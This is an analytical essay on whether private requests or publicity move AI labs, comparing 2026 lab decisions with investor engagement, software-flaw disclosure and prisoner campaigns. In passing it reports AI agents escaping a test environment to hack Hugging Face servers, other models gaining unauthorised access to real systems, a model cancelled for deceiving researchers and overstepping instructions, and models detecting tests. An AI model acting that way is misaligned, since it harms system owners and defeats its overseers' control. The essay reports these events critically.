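A private report led to OpenAI's repair in July 2025, about two months before the public heard of either. Unless both OpenAI and CAISI misrepresented what happened, this refutes the strong claim that only publicity moves labs. The severed telecommunications contract is also evidence against that claim, though it is complicated by the fact that a government made the request. Neither case refutes the milder claim that private pressure rarely works. Nor does either rule out that labs agree to private requests mainly when they fear the consequences of refusing, although they may fear regulators more than newspapers.

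Even for testers' reports, we can't calculate how often private reporting leads to changes. OpenAI said it had "triaged" (sorted by urgency) more than a dozen reports from AISI and listed repairs that followed from some of them, but it didn't say how many led to no change. A complete count would still cover only technical faults found by testers the company had invited, and private reports should succeed most often with faults like these.

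An invented example shows how misleading such a count could be. Suppose labs fix 90% of privately reported technical flaws but agree to only 5% of private requests for policy changes. If 90 out of every 100 requests concern technical flaws, the overall success rate is about 82%. If only ten do, it is about 14%. The known repairs could come from either situation, just as the public record could come from either of the imaginary worlds described earlier.

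Better figures for technical faults may become available. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic began taking reports of possible jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. If Anthropic published how many reports it received, how many it accepted and how long each repair took, outsiders could calculate a success rate for these reports. They would still know very little about what happens when an employee asks a manager to delay a launch.

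## Resignations, dismissals and slower releases in autumn 2026

Delaying a model is one of the most expensive things anyone can ask of an AI lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did it in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Both decisions became public after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that reached about 100 million people, so a critic could easily credit him with both. But the companies also had to consider failed tests, hacks by their own models, letters from Congress and planned share sales.

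### From the Hugging Face hack to the delayed training run

- **July 21:** OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. About a week later, Anthropic reports that its own models had also gained access to real computer systems without permission.
- **Late July:** More than 1,100 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, ask the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).
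- **August 4:** The UK's AI Security Institute reveals that agents running on an OpenAI model took two unsanctioned actions during its tests. Representative Casar's office later cites them in an oversight letter to OpenAI.
- **August 26:** METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, publishes its report.
- **Early September:** Anthropic says it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).
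- **September 3:** The New York Times reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation.
- **September 8:** Coxon announces his resignation on X.
- **September 12:** Altman promises outside evaluators access like an employee's.
- **September 28:** The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirms it.
- **October 1:** The Journal reports that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers.
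- **October 8:** The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.
- **October 16:** Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill.
- **November 16:** OpenAI announces agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR.
- **November 30:** Amodei announces the training delay.

A decision made in this period was likely to come soon after bad publicity, whatever its cause. Eight of these dates brought exposure or criticism of one of the two companies: July 21, August 4 and 26, September 3 and 8, and October 1, 8 and 16. Of the 133 days from July 21 to November 30, 105 fell within the three weeks beginning on one of those dates, so a lab that made its decision on a random day would have had a 79% chance of appearing to react to publicity. Even if every decision caused by publicity came within three weeks, a decision in that window would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3,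 which would raise the probability that publicity caused it from 50% to 56%.

The dates of the two slowdowns are also announcement dates. OpenAI and Anthropic had made the decisions earlier, perhaps before some of this publicity.

The rival explanations have to be compared on other evidence:

| Possible cause | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|
| Failed internal tests | OpenAI reports poor results | None reported |
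| Security incidents | The July hack had shown what misbehaving agents could do | Amodei says no incident prompted it |
| Officials' demands | Members of Congress had questioned OpenAI about the hack, but no demand about this model is known | No demand for a delay is known |
| A planned share sale | Could favour caution or speed | Could favour caution or speed |
| Earlier plans | OpenAI had planned to launch in October | Amodei had publicly supported slower development since July |
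| Publicity | Critics had attacked OpenAI over the hack and the Astra models | Critics had asked why labs didn't slow down by themselves |

Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. The share sales explain little, because the share price would suffer if a new model caused a disaster but might also suffer if the model wasn't released.

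### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers want. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help. A deceptive model can do more damage when nobody is checking each step.

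Jain's explanation comes from the company, but it is unflattering. A company that wanted an excuse to delay a launch could have cited costs or a technical problem, without admitting that its newest model tried to deceive its researchers. In public, OpenAI said more mildly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

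Outsiders seem to have learned about GPT-6.1 Astra only when the Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled it, so they can't have campaigned against its release. But they had criticised related models. On September 1, The Information published an article about security concerns over the technique behind OpenAI's Astra models. Such coverage and the uproar over Coxon could have made executives more afraid of releasing another model that misbehaved.

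OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about two weeks after Coxon's posts, in the week before the Journal's report. If public alarm alone had been enough to stop a release, OpenAI would probably have held back those two as well as GPT-6.1 Astra. The known difference is that Astra had failed its alignment tests, although it may also have been more capable and therefore riskier.

This is good evidence against publicity as the only cause. It doesn't rule out a combination, in which OpenAI takes bad test results seriously only while people are watching. To test that, we would need to know what OpenAI did with a model that scored as badly in a quieter period. Its pause over the summer helps a little, because it came before Coxon's resignation and so didn't depend on it. But OpenAI disclosed that pause after the Hugging Face hack had become public, and there has been no quiet period since.

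OpenAI would probably have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even if Coxon had stayed. If so, the people who ran the tests persuaded executives in private to give up a major launch, which counts against the strong claim that only publicity moves labs. They were better placed than an ordinary employee with a concern, because OpenAI had asked for their results and had a standard the model was supposed to meet.

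Jackson thought that the decision was right but that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Leaving such decisions to companies also limits the evidence about them. If executives had overruled the testers and released the model, outsiders might never have heard that anyone objected.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay that he presented as a sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI development (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models (reproduced on LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That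 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It therefore moved the start from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. This denial is better evidence than a vague assurance, because many employees would know if it was false. Anthropic had also admitted in September that incidents had caused its earlier pause. But a company preparing to sell shares has a good reason not to announce a new breach. Even if the denial is accurate, the July incidents may have influenced how much security executives thought the next model needed.

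Some evidence supports the explanation that the delay was planned anyway. Amodei signed the July statement about six weeks before Coxon resigned, so Coxon didn't persuade him that AI development should slow down. But the statement asked for an international effort backed by the US government and didn't commit Anthropic to any delay. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could, in theory, stop on its own. A voluntary delay is an obvious answer to that criticism, so publicity about the July statement is at least as plausible a cause as publicity about Coxon.

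Persuading Congress may have been another purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law and described Anthropic's voluntary actions as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". A chief executive who asks lawmakers to slow his whole industry is more convincing if his own company has gone first. Amodei also mentioned a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but to support putting outside evaluators inside labs, not to explain the delay.

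Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raised the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was about to spend its computing power on the later stages of training anyway. The delay would then be a normal gap in the schedule. An internal training plan from the summer might confirm or refute this, but none is public. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that the essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, which a gap in the schedule wouldn't require.

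Forecasters doubt that the six-week delay to the training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new model to develop more capable ones. The forecasters expect this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic continues it throughout the period of fastest progress.

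Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors and still barely slow AI progress, as the forecasters estimated. That small effect is weak evidence that he meant the delay as a gesture for the public, because his stated aim was better security and alignment for this particular model, which the forecasters' figure doesn't measure.

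Publicity may have contributed to the delay, but so may the July incidents, the campaign for a federal law and Amodei's own earlier beliefs. Assigning each a percentage of the credit would be a mistake, since even the date of the decision isn't public. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and is sometimes forced into it "in ways that are not obvious". Nobody outside the company can yet tell which happened in this case.

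### What Coxon and the three researchers could know

Minutes or emails could show why the labs made these decisions. Without them, people who have left are the main critical witnesses. The researchers OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All four witnesses described some things they had experienced and drew conclusions that went further:

| Witness | What they experienced | What they inferred | What they stood to lose or gain |
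|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Models that recognise when people are testing them, and colleagues who fear human extinction | Pressure to race will make labs cut corners | Gave up unvested Anthropic equity, kept OpenAI equity, became famous |
| Korbak | A meeting where OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR | OpenAI might use the dismissals to restrict METR | Lost his job and has a reputation to defend |
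| Wang | A complaint from OpenAI that she had accessed an executive's email | Others who raise concerns could be next | Lost her job and has a reputation to defend |
| Balesni | Discussions with board members and executives about his work with other companies | OpenAI fired the three for putting safety first | Lost his job and has a reputation to defend |

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to know what some of his colleagues believed. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A Fortune headline credited him with three years "at the lab", which made him sound like a much better witness to Anthropic's conduct than he was.

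He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is a reasonable prediction about companies in a race, even from someone who had never worked at one. His time inside the company makes him more credible when he describes models that detect when they are being tested, but it adds little to his prediction about how Anthropic will behave.

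Coxon said he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing equity he had already earned, while Coxon gave up equity he would have received by staying. Suppose a researcher who believed his own warning was five times as likely to leave at that point as one who mainly wanted attention. The probability that Coxon was sincere would then rise from, say, 50% to 83%. But a sincere researcher would give up the same equity whether he was right or wrong about how competition affects labs, so the resignation is almost no evidence on that question.

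His remaining equity in OpenAI gave him a possible reason to criticise its main rival, but he also attacked OpenAI, which could have lowered the value of that equity.

Some people still working at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Because Hubinger could have lost his job for saying this, his reply makes it more likely that Coxon described the danger accurately. It is not evidence that Anthropic had refused a private request.

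Coxon isn't known to have raised his concerns inside Anthropic first, and his complaint was largely about the race between companies, which no manager at Anthropic could have ended alone. His resignation therefore shouldn't count as a case where private pressure failed and publicity succeeded. It prompted a quick political response. The Associated Press reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to OpenAI that day, but his letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) drew on METR's report and the Times' coverage of the Hugging Face investigation, which had both appeared before the resignation.

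### Why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers

OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

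*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, disputes the word "clear". It describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was developing its internal policies in real time. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, and the letter says he made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood. OpenAI could answer this by publishing the policy with its date. Korbak's account would be much weaker if the rule existed before his messages to METR and plainly covered them, while OpenAI's would be much weaker if it wrote the rule afterwards.

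The company's explanation fits Wang's case better than the other two, because access to an executive's email is an ordinary information security issue. She and her colleagues say that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. Those claims should be easy to check, since IT requests and emails carry dates. If they are accurate, dismissal was harsh, but that doesn't prove OpenAI wanted to punish her for her views on safety.

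Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He could know what he had shared and what his managers had told him, but he could only infer their motive. The letter also mentions rumours about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. According to the letter, OpenAI never raised the matter with the three, so they may not know everything the investigators considered.

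Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced only because executives disliked their work with outsiders. The best test would be to check how OpenAI treated employees outside the safety teams who mishandled similar information. If they kept their jobs, the company's explanation would be incomplete even if every violation was real. OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence either way, because employers often refuse to discuss dismissals whatever the reason.

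The letter denies that any of the three leaked information to The Information or told the press about their dismissals. They were no longer employees when they published the letter, and the Journal had reported the story a week earlier. So their case didn't follow the usual order, in which people try private pressure, fail and then choose publicity. Much of their work had been private pressure. Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it.

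The three former OpenAI employees wrote that, until the previous week, they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This makes their account of OpenAI's earlier culture more credible, because people who have just lost their jobs have a strong motive to say that nobody ever listened. It also counts slightly against the milder claim that private pressure rarely works, but their statement doesn't identify any particular change that they won by arguing in private. They may also have wanted to sound loyal to the colleagues and oversight bodies they hoped to persuade.

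### METR's work after the letter

The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside evaluators could see. The next day, OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

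OpenAI partly delivered the "employee level" access Altman had promised, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, with rules on what they may see. Apollo also won the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so outsiders may learn what it couldn't examine.

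The dismissals don't explain all of these limits, because OpenAI had restricted outsiders before. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, the Times reported that OpenAI gave investigators of the Hugging Face hack only one week of data and limited their access in other ways. The new programme may be an improvement on that investigation, but it is a retreat from Altman's promise.

It is also unclear who deserves credit for the programme. OpenAI presented it as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that the company didn't mention Altman's promise of September 12, which was a response to a similar promise by Anthropic. Altman made his promise four weeks before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. But the letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop METR, since doing so would have seemed to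 prove the researchers right. If so, publicity prevented a change instead of causing one, and a list of changes at labs would miss that effect.

Anthropic may also have influenced other labs through private pressure. Amodei says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would put real pressure on them, because labs compete hard for researchers. But the story is flattering to Anthropic, and Amodei names no company that changed for this reason. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may mention a safety practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about why they lost them.

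### How dismissals affect later objections

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Former employees can hear this from friends, but the friends who contact them are probably more worried than average. Still, the dismissals could plausibly have this effect. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason verbally, not in writing. Employees who don't know exactly why he was dismissed can't tell which messages to an outside evaluator are safe, and the simplest precaution is to send none.

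Fear of this kind would reduce private requests and also distort the public record. In the imaginary World A, outsiders knew of two of the labs' 40 quiet fixes and all six fixes that followed publicity. Suppose dismissals frighten staff out of raising half of their concerns, while the labs still fix 40% of those they hear. The labs then make 20 quiet fixes, and outsiders learn of one. The most determined staff still make 12 refusals public, and the labs still fix six of those problems. The share of known fixes that followed publicity rises from 75% to 86%, although the labs are just as willing to grant a private request as before.

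If staff also stop talking to outside evaluators, even that one quiet fix may never become public. Every change on record would then appear to have been caused by publicity.

Dismissals could instead push some staff to go public. A researcher who expects to be fired for objecting internally may resign publicly, or go to a reporter without telling her manager first. The company would then lose its chance to fix the problem quietly. More public complaints would come from people who had never objected privately, and outsiders might wrongly conclude that they had tried everything else.

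The silence would also weaken a check on the labs' own claims. When LessWrong readers discussed whether Anthropic's training delay was real, Jacob Young argued that somebody would blow the whistle if it was only a cover for racing ahead. That depends on employees believing they can speak up without ruining their careers, and OpenAI's dismissals may have made staff at other labs more cautious too.

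Outside evaluators could partly make up for this. The letter had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's rules for its new programme include a section on discussions with employees. If staff trust these rules, METR or Apollo may hear objections that employees wouldn't take to a newspaper.

In principle, one could measure whether OpenAI's staff have become more fearful. Before the dismissals, 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would suggest people had become afraid to sign, though some might have changed their minds. The number of calls to OpenAI's staff hotline before and after October 1 would be better evidence, especially if the company also published how many led it to change something.

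## Fields that record both private and public pressure

AI labs don't publish how many private requests they receive or grant. Researchers in three fields outside AI dealt with a similar lack of public data by using the records of people who had applied the pressure. A pension fund had kept its letters to companies, a clearing house for software flaws had logged the reports it handled, and American officials had drawn up a long list of political prisoners before choosing which of them to campaign for. These records include refusals and quiet successes that a collection of news stories would miss.

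### A pension fund's letters to 45 companies

TIAA-CREF, a pension fund for American university teachers, used to write privately to companies whose governance it wanted to change. Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998), in *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations*, studied its correspondence with 45 companies between 1992 and 1996. The fund reached an agreement more than 95% of the time, and in more than 70% of cases it did so without shareholders voting on its proposal. The researchers checked independently and found that at least 87% of the companies had taken steps to comply with the agreements.

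The fund reached agreements with at least 43 companies, at least 32 of them without a shareholder vote. Someone who had only the public record of votes would have missed most of these successes.

But a company that refused a request from TIAA-CREF could expect the fund to put a proposal to a vote of all the shareholders. The result of such a vote often doesn't bind the company, but a large vote against management is public and embarrassing. So the study refutes the idea that companies change only after exposure, but not the idea that they agree in private because they fear what will happen in public.

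The requests may also have been easy to grant. One of the fund's causes was confidential voting, which stops managers from finding out how each shareholder voted. This was meant to free shareholders who do business with a company to vote against its managers. According to NBER's *Does Confidential Proxy Voting Matter?* (2003), companies that adopted it saw no significant change in voting outcomes. A company that agreed to confidential voting therefore gave up very little, and the fund could count the agreement as a success even though it made little difference.

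Even so, checking compliance was a good idea, and it would be just as useful for AI labs. Anthropic's promise to revise its draft bill, for example, would count as an agreement but not yet as compliance.

### Why another investor succeeded only 18% of the time

Dimson, Karakaş and Li studied a much larger set of private requests and found a much lower success rate. Their data came from a large, unnamed investor with a strong commitment to responsible investment. Karakaş's summary of the work, *Active Ownership* (2015), describes 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor succeeded in 18% of them overall, with a rate of 24% for governance but only 13% for environmental and social issues.

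Dimson and his colleagues counted a success only when the company had made the change, whereas the 95% for TIAA-CREF is the share of targets that reached an agreement. This difference explains only a small part of the gap, because at least 87% of TIAA-CREF's targets also took action.

The unit of counting may matter more. The larger study counted sequences, about three and a half per company. If each sequence had an independent 18% chance of success, a company with three or four would have had roughly a 50% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because Karakaş reports that an earlier success with a company made later ones more likely, which would have concentrated successes in fewer companies. Still, an investor that counted each company with at least one success would report a far higher success rate than one that counted every sequence.

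The choice of targets and requests probably explains much of the rest. TIAA-CREF wrote to only 45 companies in about five years, so it could have picked those most likely to agree, though the small number doesn't prove that it did. The other investor tended to approach large, mature companies with poor performance and governance, whose managers may be unusually reluctant to take advice. More than half of its requests concerned environmental and social issues, where improvements tend to be costly.

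The larger study may also have missed some successes. Successful requests took a median of one year and an average of nearly a year and a half, so some that the investor made in 2009 may have succeeded after the data ended.

Both percentages may include changes that companies had planned anyway. Karakaş found that companies' profitability and governance improved after successful requests compared with unsuccessful ones, and he interprets this as a benefit of shareholder pressure. But companies that were already improving may have been the most willing to agree. If a third of the changes would have happened anyway, the investor's real success rate would be 12% rather than 18%.

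The study offers some evidence that companies respond to the threat of publicity, but does not establish it. Requests were more likely to succeed when a company had a reputation to protect, and this mattered most for environmental and social requests. The investor owned shares in the companies, so it had reason to avoid damaging them, but it also worked with other active investors and outside groups, some of which may have been more willing to cause trouble. A company might also have cared about its customers' opinion without expecting anyone to attack it.

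Later research has looked at investors who act together. *Active Ownership* had already found that collaboration helped, particularly with environmental and social requests. An earlier version of an international study by the same researchers covered 1,671 engagements with 964 companies, according to a summary from PRI, a network of investors that promotes responsible investment. The latest version, *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026), concludes that leadership is decisive. Engagement worked when a few lead investors did the talking with the support of many others.

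*Can Institutional Investors Improve Corporate Governance Through Collective Action?* (2015) used the private communications of a formal coalition of investors in Canada and found that the coalition's private requests influenced whether companies let shareholders vote on executive pay, whether they required directors to win a majority of votes, and how they structured and disclosed pay. This is further evidence that private pressure can work, but the investors were again asking for governance reforms they could vote on.

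### Software flaws before and after publication

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can report it privately to the vendor (the company or project that makes the program) or publish it. Security researchers have argued for decades about which is better. Publication embarrasses the vendor and warns its customers, but it also helps attackers find the flaw.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tried to measure how publishing software flaws affects vendors. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, with records from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives reports of flaws and passes them to vendors. They estimated that publication made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that publishing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

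"137% more likely" describes an increase in the rate at which vendors repaired flaws that were still open, not in the share of flaws repaired. If a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a repair on any given day, publication would raise it to about 4.7%. If the daily chance stayed constant in each case, the average wait would fall by 29 days, from 50 to about 21. Real vendors don't have a constant daily chance, but the example shows how the two estimates can be consistent. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), again estimated that publication multiplied the rate by nearly two and a half.

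This is an effect on timing. Many of the flaws would have been repaired without publication, only later.

Private reports also put pressure on vendors, because CERT/CC at the time normally published a flaw 45 days after telling the vendor about it, whether or not a repair was ready. The study compares flaws that were already public with flaws that were often published later, so it may understate how much more slowly vendors would repair flaws if they expected permanent secrecy.

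Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis. If so, the quality of a private report affects how well it works. The difference may also arise because CERT/CC handled more important flaws, although the researchers accounted for severity in some form and found that vendors repaired severe flaws faster.

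The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted figures from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had released. Its graph of how many flaws remained open over time seemed to contradict the popular belief that publishing flaws makes vendors fix them faster. A simple graph can give that impression even if the belief is true, because people may publish different kinds of flaws from those they report privately.

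In an invented example, vendors take 20 days to repair a severe flaw reported privately and 10 days if it is published. They take 100 days to repair a minor flaw reported privately and 60 days if it is published. Publication makes them faster in both cases. But if 90% of private reports concern severe flaws and 90% of published flaws are minor, the average repair takes 28 days after a private report and 55 days after publication. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that publicity slows vendors down.

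The same mistake is possible with AI labs, and it could make publicity look either more or less effective than it is. Publicity will look more effective if staff take only the worst problems to newspapers and labs fix the worst problems fastest.

More recent evidence suggests that publication can also do harm without speeding up repairs. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 flaws by Kenna Security, which sells tools for managing such flaws, and the Cyentia Institute. When somebody released working attack code before a repair existed, criminals got a head start, and companies showed no more urgency in fixing the flaw. This doesn't directly contradict Arora and colleagues, because attack code is more dangerous than a description of a flaw, and much of the analysis concerns companies' security teams rather than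 the vendors that write repairs. Attackers had exploited all 473 flaws, so the sample leaves out any that vendors fixed before anyone could use them.

### Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline

Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It reports each flaw privately and gives the vendor 90 days to fix it. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details anyway.

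In early 2022, the team reviewed the 376 flaws it had reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 (93%) and declined to fix 14. The other 11 were still open, a few of them within the deadline. Fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. In 2021, 14% of flaws needed the short extension that Project Zero allows, and only one went past it.

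Outsiders can calculate a success rate here because Project Zero normally publishes flaws whether or not vendors have fixed them. Its disclosure rate is close to 100%, while the rate for quiet fixes at AI labs is unknown.

Deciding which kind of pressure succeeded is harder. When a vendor repairs a flaw on day 52, nothing has appeared in the press, so a supporter of private pressure could count the repair as a private success. A supporter of publicity could reply that the vendor was working against a publication date. Both descriptions are accurate, because the vendor received a private request with a dated threat of publicity. Classifying the case as wholly private or wholly public would settle the argument by definition.

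The 93% doesn't show how much the threat contributed, because Project Zero has no comparison group of similar flaws that it reported without a deadline. The average of 52 days suggests that many vendors weren't waiting until the deadline. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so it can't by itself explain the improvement from 80 days to 52. Vendors may have hired more security staff or found better ways to release repairs. They may also have needed a few years to learn that Project Zero would enforce its deadline.

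A fairer test would be to report similar flaws with randomly assigned deadlines and compare the repair times. Nobody could responsibly do this with a flaw that endangers people, but an AI evaluator could try it with minor ones. If labs took as long with a 90-day deadline as with a 30-day one, the deadline would probably have little effect.

Project Zero's reports became even harder to classify in July 2025, when it began a trial of announcing some details early. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the affected vendor and product and says when the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. Customers can then ask the vendor about a repair long before attackers learn how the flaw works, so the vendor faces some publicity almost from the start.

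### A campaign to free twenty women

In 2015, the US government ran a public campaign to free twenty women who were political prisoners in various countries. Most research on such campaigns measures only public criticism, because outsiders can see few records of diplomats' private conversations. Myrick and Weinstein studied both in *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*. They compared the twenty women with two other groups and interviewed American officials about what had happened in private.

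The first comparison group consisted of women whom the State Department had considered for the campaign but left out, so they should have resembled the women in the campaign. But officials may have chosen women who already seemed likely to be released, which would make the campaign look more effective than it was.

The comparison group was women imprisoned at the same time in the countries the campaign targeted. This comparison helps rule out a general amnesty or a change of government as the explanation, since either could have freed women in both groups. Its weakness is that the featured women may have been better known, or facing less serious charges, than other prisoners in the same country.

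Governments released the featured women at a higher rate than women in either comparison group, and Myrick and Weinstein concluded that the campaign had been highly effective. Two comparisons with different weaknesses are more convincing than one. But the campaign included only twenty women, so each release changes the rate by five percentage points, and Washington's greater interest in these women could have biased both comparisons.

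Myrick and Weinstein concluded that the publicity had worked mainly on the American government. They also looked for evidence of the usual explanations for such a result, that foreign governments felt ashamed or that the campaign stirred up activists and other governments against them, and found little for either in their interviews or in media coverage.

Before the campaign, an official who wanted to help a prisoner had to compete with colleagues who cared more about trade, military cooperation or other business with the same country. These disagreements could go on indefinitely. Once the government had publicly named a woman it wanted freed, officials who cared about her case could use the attention to get a decision. Diplomats then bargained privately with the foreign government and offered it specific inducements.

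So publicity made possible the private pressure that got the women out. Someone who knew only about the campaign and the releases would have given publicity too much credit for changing foreign governments' minds, and knowing only about the private talks wouldn't have explained why they took place. Press coverage of OpenAI's restructuring also brought in officials who then negotiated in private, but they could threaten to go to court and didn't have to offer anything.

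American officials were well placed to describe arguments inside their own government, but they could only infer why a foreign government had released someone, and diplomats have some motive to credit diplomacy. The finding about deadlock in Washington is therefore better supported than the finding that shame mattered little abroad.

The deadlock explanation could also apply inside a lab. A safety team may have been asking for a better test for months while product managers objected and no executive decided. A news story could force the decision even if the executives learned nothing new from it. A researcher would have to ask employees what they had proposed before the story appeared, and who had opposed it, to tell whether the story broke a deadlock or the lab gave in to critics.

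Research on China suggests that the timing of publicity also matters. Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist, studied Chinese political prisoners who had sought attention for their cases between 1994 and 2017. According to The World's *Protest projections* (2022), he recorded whether international human rights groups, major foreign media or the State Department had highlighted each case, and whether the prisoner was released before the sentence ended. He found that international attention helped only if it came early.

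Early attention may work because officials haven't yet committed to a long imprisonment. The cases that attract attention late may also be the ones in which the authorities have already resisted everything else. An AI concern that reaches the press after a year of private refusals would resemble these late cases, and if publicity failed then, that wouldn't show that earlier publicity would have failed.

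Gruffydd-Jones opens with Wei Jingsheng, China's most famous dissident. The authorities released him in September 1993, nine days before the decision on who would host the 2000 Olympics, for which China was on the shortlist. Wei said that prisoners like him would not be free without public campaigning. But the outcry had lasted fourteen years, he had only six months left to serve, and the authorities detained him again in 1994. The date of his release suggests that China gave way because it wanted the Games, not because of publicity alone. Liu Xiaobo, by contrast, won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison and died in custody.

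### What carries over to AI companies

Evidence from the three fields makes it unlikely that the strong claim, that only publicity works, is true of organisations in general. The evidence is much less useful for estimating how often private pressure works on AI labs, because success in those fields depended heavily on what people asked for and what they could do if refused.

| Field | Result | Power behind the private request | Main difference from AI labs |
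|---|---|---|---|
| TIAA-CREF's letters | Agreement more than 95% of the time | A shareholder vote | Most critics of labs have no vote |
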